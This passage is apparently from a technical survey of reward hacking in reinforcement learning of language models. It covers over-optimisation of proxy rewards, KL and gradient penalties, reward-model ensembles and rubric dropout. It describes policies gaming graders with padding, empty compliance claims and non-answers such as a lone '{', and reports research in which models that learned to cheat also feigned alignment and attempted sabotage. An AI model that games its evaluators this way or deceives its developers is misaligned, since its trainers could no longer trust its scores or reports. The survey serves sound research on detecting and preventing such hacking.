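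Bonuses for effort have the same weakness as the process reward model that gave high scores to "Understand pattern". Yang and colleagues warn that dense rewards can teach a model to imitate rigorous reasoning by inserting transition words and logical markers. A tool-use bonus is safer if it depends on the result, for example on whether the answer uses the rows a database query returned. That requires a checker that compares the answer with the result, not just a count of calls.

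### Easier problems and temporary bonuses

A curriculum makes success less rare by changing the problems while keeping the reward the same. Yang and colleagues describe two kinds, which control either the problem's difficulty or the model's starting point. In the two-step task, a designer could supply a correct first step and ask the model only for the second. Success would rise from 1% to 10%, and the share of groups of eight with at least one success from 7.7% to 57%. The model still gets a reward only for complete success, so a curriculum adds no new bonus to exploit. But the designer needs easier problems or partial solutions, and has to remove the help in time for the model to practise whole problems.

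Designers can also keep a bonus and fade it out. Forbes and colleagues describe a method called policy-invariant explicit shaping, which multiplies the shaping reward by a coefficient ζ that starts at 1 and falls after every episode:

ζ ← max(0, ζ − 1/C)

If C is 1,000, the bonus has half its original weight after 500 episodes and none after 1,000. Training then continues on the task reward alone, ideally long enough to undo any unwanted behavior the model has learned.

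In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel ζ as it cancels other weights, so the bonus may stay at full strength until ζ reaches zero and then disappear all at once. Normalising the rewards separately before applying ζ would make the bonus fade as intended. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation among the features of current systems that make it necessary to re-examine the guarantees for shaping.

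Switching off the bonus doesn't necessarily undo the habits the model learned from it. If the model still fails every attempt at a hard problem, all the advantages are zero, and only a KL penalty would discourage the empty tags or stock phrases it learned to produce there.

Preserving the optimal policy also doesn't ensure that training finds it. Forbes and colleagues tested several methods that preserve the optimal policy, including the fading coefficient, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare. None of them beat an ordinary exploration bonus without that guarantee. Their own method did better by adjusting the bonus only where it would change which action is best, but it has to estimate future task rewards and future bonuses separately, using networks that GRPO doesn't have.

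## Why quality falls when a proxy reward is pushed too far

Selecting responses by an imperfect measure of quality favors responses that the measure overrates, as well as responses that are good. This happens even without training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then has an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of only about 1.8, with error making up the rest.

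Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error both average zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

s·Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error))

With errors of this kind, the score overstates the gain, but expected quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for example if they grow as the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. A reward model may have learned from its training data that longer answers are better. The policy then writes longer answers, and past some length the extra words stop helping while the score keeps rising. Both the overstated gain and the fall in quality are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

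### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward could ever lower the true one. Let J₁(π) be policy π's average true reward and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

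One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if each policy always cleans the same rooms, because leaving out the kitchen can then create ties between policies but never reverses their order.

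That safe case disappears once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, both rewards average 0.6. If it instead cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, the proxy falls to 0.5 while the true reward rises to 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for sets of policies that include every small adjustment of some policy's probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies with a nearly maximal proxy reward does not prevent hacking.

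Training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so an incomplete set of rules will almost always be hackable. The checker in the database example scores a policy that always writes "SELECT 1" above one that answers correctly but reads a forbidden table once in a thousand queries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. An evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, so a fabricated proof may score as well as a valid one.

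Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Their definition counts every reversal, including tiny ones and those that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. This definition assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and counts the result as hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference. A policy that has passed its best point but still earns more true reward than the reference does not count as hacking.

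### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. They defined the policy's distance from its starting point as d = √KL and found that two formulas fitted their results:

- For best-of-n selection, the true reward is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, it is d(α − β·log d).

The initial policy's reward is set to zero. The coefficient α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably does not hold very close to the start.

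At the peak, the derivative is zero. For best-of-n selection this means α − 2βd = 0, and for reinforcement learning α − β·log d − β = 0. Solving these equations gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

In an illustrative reinforcement learning run with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at about 1.5, where d is e², or 7.4, and the KL divergence is about 55. The reward is 1.25 at half that distance and 0.9 at twice that distance, and the gain is gone at d = 20. For any α and β, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the best gain, while going to twice the distance leaves 61%, so it is better to stop somewhat early than somewhat late.

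For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, reaching the peak at d = 2.5 takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring such curves with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

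Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

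The design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues ran all the experiments in one setting, with models too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately. They warn that the formulas may fail for more capable models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with open models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of data. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain can be at most

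σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit explains why gains grow roughly in proportion to √K at first. The second means that optimising beyond a K of about log(pM) brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

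Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak reward depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward, though for the smallest proxy a linear fit in log M was about as good. They used best-of-n selection and reweighted sampled responses, and left reinforcement learning for future work.

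Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking intact, so selecting by the proxy does no harm. It also cites an analysis in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

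### What a KL penalty can prevent

Designers use a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward is still a valid measure, but in Gao and colleagues' runs it acted much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward about the same. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The KL penalty discourages making rare responses common, so it offers little protection against exploits that the reference model already produces. Raising an exploit's share of responses from 10% to 90% requires a KL of at least 1.8, while raising it from one in a million to 90% requires about 12. The run in the example above reached a peak KL of 55, which is more than enough for either increase. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise notes that limiting KL keeps exploits rare only if both the limit and the reference model's rate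 of exploits are small.

The KL penalty can fail even when the KL divergence is tiny if extreme errors are not rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true quality.

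To see how, let a policy write responses with errors above t with probability c/t. These add at least c to the average proxy reward, and their KL cost is about

(c/t)·log( (c/t) / P(error > t) )

where P is the probability under the reference model. Let c be 10 and suppose that P(error > t) = 1/t³. With t at 1,000, the policy writes such a response 1% of the time, at a KL cost of about 0.15. With t at 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 responses, at a cost of about 0.0003. The average proxy reward still rises by 10, but nearly all the responses are as good or bad as before. If P(error > t) were exp(−t), the cost would be about 10 in both cases.

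Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, which is an advantage of simple rules. An unbounded sum, such as the step scores that reached 146 points for empty steps, has no such guarantee.

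Light-tailed errors do not by themselves prevent quality from falling. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens if quality has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Quality falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. In their example of such dependence, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but has large errors for middling ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go mostly to middling responses.

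A penalty other than KL divergence may help when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) artificially made proxy rewards heavy-tailed. With KL regularisation, the gold reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. Higher-order Rényi divergences, which put more weight on the largest increases in probability, kept the two rewards more closely linked.

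### Length, repetition and relevance as a reward

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, asked whether a few hand-written features could track a gold reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps they compared the hand-written score with that of a gold model with 34 billion parameters. They built the score in stages:

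1. Length is the number of words divided by 100.
2. Repetition lowers the score. This factor is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the total number.
3. Relevance is the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the response.
4. For closed questions, which need a specific answer, the final version drops length and rewards similarity to a reference answer instead of relevance to the question.

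Kim and Seo multiplied the features, which worked better than adding them. The table gives the rank correlation between the hand-written and gold scores during training, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together:

| Reward | Anthropic-HH data | AlpacaFarm data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Final version | 0.99 | 0.97 |

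When length was the only proxy reward, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of training. A single simple rule can therefore produce the same kind of curve as a learned reward model. With the final version of the proxy reward, the gold reward kept rising.

Training on the AlpacaFarm data with the final version of the hand-written reward raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 23.2% to 37.2% and left the score on a collection of other language tasks at 34.9. Training with the gold model as the reward raised the win rate further, to 44.0%, but lowered the other score to 17.3. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the hand-written reward picked the better response in only 59.5% of pairs, compared with 85.1% for the gold model. Accuracy on fixed pairs is therefore an unreliable guide to how a reward will work in training.

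This case favoured simple rules, because Kim and Seo added features to match this particular gold model. Their method also needed reference answers for the closed questions and GPT-4 to sort questions into open and closed. The study covers general helpfulness but not safety or reasoning. When Kim and Seo trained stronger models for 10,000 steps, the gold reward levelled off and often fluctuated.

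### Stopping early and combining reward models

Early stopping, like constraints that hold a reward at its useful level, requires a measure of quality separate from the reward, such as human ratings or a more reliable checker. The designer uses this measure to score saved versions of the policy and keeps the best one. Quality can collapse suddenly, as Skalse and colleagues note, so occasional checks may miss the best version.

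An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining them:

- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

If the five scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the mean is 3 and the lowest is 2. The variance is 4, so with λ at 0.5 the third method gives 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Using the mean still rewards a response that one model scores too high, while the other two methods remove that advantage.

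The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, the team reversed 25% of the labels in some runs. In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores prevented over-optimisation, but using the mean score did not when the labels were noisy.

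With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. An ensemble requires training five reward models and running all of them on every response. Coste and colleagues consider the extra computation fairly small because the models are copies of one pretrained model.

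*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. For the same reason, five graders using one incomplete rubric would all miss any requirement it leaves out.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

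Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model's parameters would alter the reward a great deal. They therefore penalise the size of the gradient, the vector that shows how the average proxy reward J responds to small parameter changes:

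maximise J − γ·‖∇J‖²

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the penalty's effect exactly would take a lot of compute, so the training code approximates it. The code computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again with the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which parameter changes would make the gradient smaller.

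The table shows accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The rule-based reward checked answers and format. The judge was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that received the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5.

| Reward and size of policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
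| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gain was much larger with the judge, which policies could fool by adding extra brackets and new tags. With rules, the penalty reduced the policy's focus on the easy format reward but made formatting slightly worse. On a chat task with learned reward models, the 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with the gradient penalty, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The gradient penalty added little computation. In the larger mathematics runs, it increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

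The method's theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly fits text. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes the same objection for rewards from checkers. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty could steer training towards a flat region where the reward is wrong. A policy that always writes "SELECT 1" may be in such a region, because every response scores 1 and the gradient is zero, so the penalty does not move the policy away.

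### Holding the default behaviour in place

An ordinary KL penalty restricts the policy on the prompts where it is supposed to improve. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the policy with a task-specific system prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's request, but compute the KL penalty with that system prompt removed. The penalty compares the policy with its frozen initial version on the same requests. They theorise that a default persona influences a model's behaviour under every prompt, so preserving it can keep bad habits from spreading.

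They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The grader had a deliberate flaw. It accepted any test function that the model defined itself, provided that the function ran without an error, so an empty test earned full marks. The results under the training prompt were:

| Training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions that exploited the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
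| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the exploit also appeared in 53.6% of responses under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. Both KL penalties, each with a weight of 0.05, almost eliminated it under all four test prompts. The new penalty kept more of the accuracy gain, but its advantage of 3.5 percentage points over the ordinary penalty under the training prompt is similar to the variation between runs.

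Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the policy less likely to try the exploit, so reinforcement learning has fewer examples of it to reinforce. That explanation fits a model that never used the exploit before training. If the initial model already wrote "SELECT 1" for many questions, the penalty would help preserve the habit. The method also requires extra responses under the default prompt during training, and the experiment covers only one small model and one known flaw.

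## Which loopholes models find, and how rewards are repaired

A flawed response can get a high rubric score because the grader misapplies a criterion or because no criterion covers the flaw. In the bicarbonate example, the rubric specifies an initial dose of about 150 mEq, so a grader that gives credit for recommending 780 mEq has misapplied it. Another response could meet every criterion but also make a false claim about the patient's other drugs, which the rubric doesn't cover. A more accurate grader would catch the wrong dose but still give full marks to the response with the false claim.

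### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, the grader was GPT-4o-mini in one training run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose grades did not affect training, then graded the responses by the same rubrics.

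Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had started to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the grader starts to credit 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects eight, the rate is 40%.

| Field and training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
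|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise to 65% is better evidence of hacking than the 39% at the start. New credit includes verdicts that flipped by chance, so a grader's mistakes are concentrated there, and the starting rate could be 39% even if the policy was not yet hacking. Some of the strong grader's rate is probably ordinary disagreement too, because GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did.

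HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, gives a partly independent check. With the weak grader, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate under the weak grader also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Each configuration was run only once.

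Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the grader's mistake. Three types account for nearly all of them, illustrated here with the bicarbonate question:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion asks for about 150 mEq over four hours, and the response gives the dose but not the period.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The response advises going slowly, and the grader credits it with a warning about overcorrection that it never gives.
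- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response discusses bicarbonate treatment in general, and the grader accepts this as the specific recommendation.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more cases of the same few weaknesses rather than new ones.

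### Rubrics that reward saying more

To look for omissions in the rubrics, the team compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the untrained model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. The same three judges, working without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
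|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the response to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Responses that satisfied more of the "contains" criteria also made more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher, so the policy apparently made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall.

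The rubric-free comparison is biased towards the untrained model's style, because its judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The size of the loss also depends on the questions, and on those from HealthBench the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Yet the policy's HealthBench rubric score rose by nearly half over the same training, so a benchmark built from rubrics can fail to show this kind of decline.

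### Which loophole comes first

A grader may have dozens of weaknesses that the policy never finds. Huang and colleagues had already seen that a judge with better accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be easier to exploit in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = (responses per step) × (share of responses with the pattern) × (share of these that the judge accepts)

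A pattern's exposure is the number of rewards per step it would earn at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of about 5. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses has an exposure of only 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

The patterns were 14 kinds of non-answer that some judges mark as correct, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is right. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote them by itself (19 of 174,760 responses), and runs that started from an unaltered policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns. In the main experiments, they replaced about a quarter of the examples in a short round of SFT with these strings, giving each pattern 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%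 of the examples. They then trained the policy on mathematics problems with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in total. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six of these runs, and the policy's own frequency alone identified it in two. In another six runs, the team seeded two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that either acceptance rate or frequency would predict the wrong pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would prevail in all six.

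Exploitation appeared in 12 of 21 seeded runs on hard prompts, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on easy prompts. The difference arises because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are accepted. On hard prompts, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training, so an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts, they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

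Exposure also explains why the accurate judge was exploitable. Lyu and colleagues retested two of the judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. The judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the judge with 93.3% accuracy. On hard prompts, policies exploited the first judge in all three runs and the second in one of three.

Training can also make a pattern more common before the reward for that pattern has much effect. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a reward by having a second judge add 0.5 points whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the response itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier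 when the feature was already associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. On an instruction-following task, the odds of finding the favoured words were slightly higher in good answers than in others, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in others, and exploitation began only at step 478. Reinforcing good answers probably makes the features that accompany them more common too, which would expose those features to the bonus more often.

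Training on HealthBench with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on the benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

### Answers that only claim to comply

SFT can introduce a loophole unintentionally. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a large model answer science questions with the rubric in view, telling it to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. They fine-tuned a smaller model on these answers, then trained it further with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the grader. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the smaller model's responses for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

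One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The response included claims that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and the grader gave it full marks. Another policy's response to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The team regraded the flagged responses with the same Qwen3-32B, this time instructing it to ignore such claims and quote supporting text. The average score across all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In 41.2% of groups, all eight responses had originally received full marks, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them and their scores had become useless for training.

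In a second run, the large model was told only to write a complete answer using the rubric, not to maximise the score. The trained policy still learned to write outlines, with lines such as "Provide a quantitative example" in place of an example. One outline about solid-state drives earned 30 points out of 30. A search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

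Starting GRPO from a model trained by on-policy distillation largely avoided both problems. In this method, the smaller model writes its own responses, and a larger model that can see the rubric supplies target probabilities for each next token. After GRPO, the search for compliance claims flagged 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the average only from 0.894 to 0.889. The smaller model never has to reproduce a complete answer by the larger model, so it may pick up fewer empty claims. However, the grader still has the same weakness, and another policy could still learn to exploit it.

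### Loopholes in scientific checkers

Hand-written checkers have omissions too. In one task for ether0, a chemistry model by Narayanan and colleagues at FutureHouse, the model must propose a molecule with a given formula and up to three given functional groups. A program counts the atoms, looks for the groups and checks that the molecule's rings and local fragments look plausible. Many molecules can pass, including some that a chemist would reject. For example, the fragment check may accept familiar fragments combined in an unreasonable way.

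FutureHouse filtered undesirable structures out of its training examples, but they reappeared when reinforcement learning resumed. The filtering had not changed what the checker rewarded. FutureHouse later changed the reward by adding a bonus for molecule quality.

*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a simpler exploit, in a model that proposes crystals and is not a language model. The reward rose as a crystal's estimated energy fell below that of competing known materials, with no upper limit. The model learned to score well by proposing crystals made of a single element, without finding better materials. The team stopped rewarding estimates based on too few known materials and penalized every single-element crystal. Because the benchmark shared parts of the reward, the team also checked results with density functional theory,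 a quantum-mechanical calculation that was not part of any reward.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to exploit a reward can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they used synthetic documents or prompts to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, but it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned with its developers and attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent. Safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the problems persisted in agentic tasks.

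In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues hypothesize that a model which exploits one reward may learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. Even the evidence that exploiting one reward leads to other misbehavior comes from fairly few experiments. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reported a similar effect after fine-tuning models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested for the effect with open-source training software and a variant of GRPO, and found some of the same misalignment.

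One objection is that Anthropic gave its model information about the exploits in advance. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which models learned to cheat "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI considered such prompts too unlike plausible training. These results fit the very low natural frequency of the patterns that Lyu and colleagues had to seed, but they do not show that stronger models, or much longer training, would be equally safe.

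Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Anthropic found that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents cheating as acceptable, stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, even though the model still learned to cheat. Riché and a co-author replied in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) that a model may learn to tie the behaviour to the training prompt, so that test results without that prompt look better than they should. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise argues that common interventions can hide misalignment that still appears when the context contains certain triggers. A designer who relies on inoculation should therefore also test the model on prompts that resemble the training environment.

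These findings concern outright cheating, mostly on code. The studies of rubric hacking measured answer quality and did not test whether a model that pads medical answers also becomes more likely to deceive or sabotage.

### Stronger graders and stricter instructions

The most direct repair is to replace the grader with a stronger one. In medicine, moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B cut the final exploitation rate from 65% to about 20%. The decline in the rubric-free overall rating also shrank, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the policy trained with the stronger grader won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model. The stronger grader also costs substantially more to run.

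A larger model is not necessarily a stronger grader, so a grader's resistance to known exploits needs its own test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest judge that Lyu and colleagues trained against, accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer on 84.7% of problems. xVerify, a 0.5-billion-parameter judge built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

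Better instructions can improve a grader without changing the underlying model. Qwen3-32B stopped crediting most of the empty claims when new instructions required it to quote the supporting text. These instructions made most of the correction, lowering the average score to 0.422, and a program that checked the quotations lowered it only slightly further, to 0.404. But the designers wrote the instructions after seeing the exploit, and a new policy might find another one that the instructions don't cover.

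### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a new random selection of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, typically 30% or 50% of them. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The grader already judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

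Dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies each response's average lead over its group by 1 − f, a factor that GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. But dropout also adds noise to the lead. Suppose one response leads its group by meeting a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. Their average leads are the same. If each criterion drops out independently, the variance of the lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 16 for the first response and 4 for the second, so at 50% dropout the variances are 4 and 1. Dropout therefore makes gains that depend on one criterion less reliable than gains spread across several. The team offers this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

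They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to questions from other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the scores from Claude were:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
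| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

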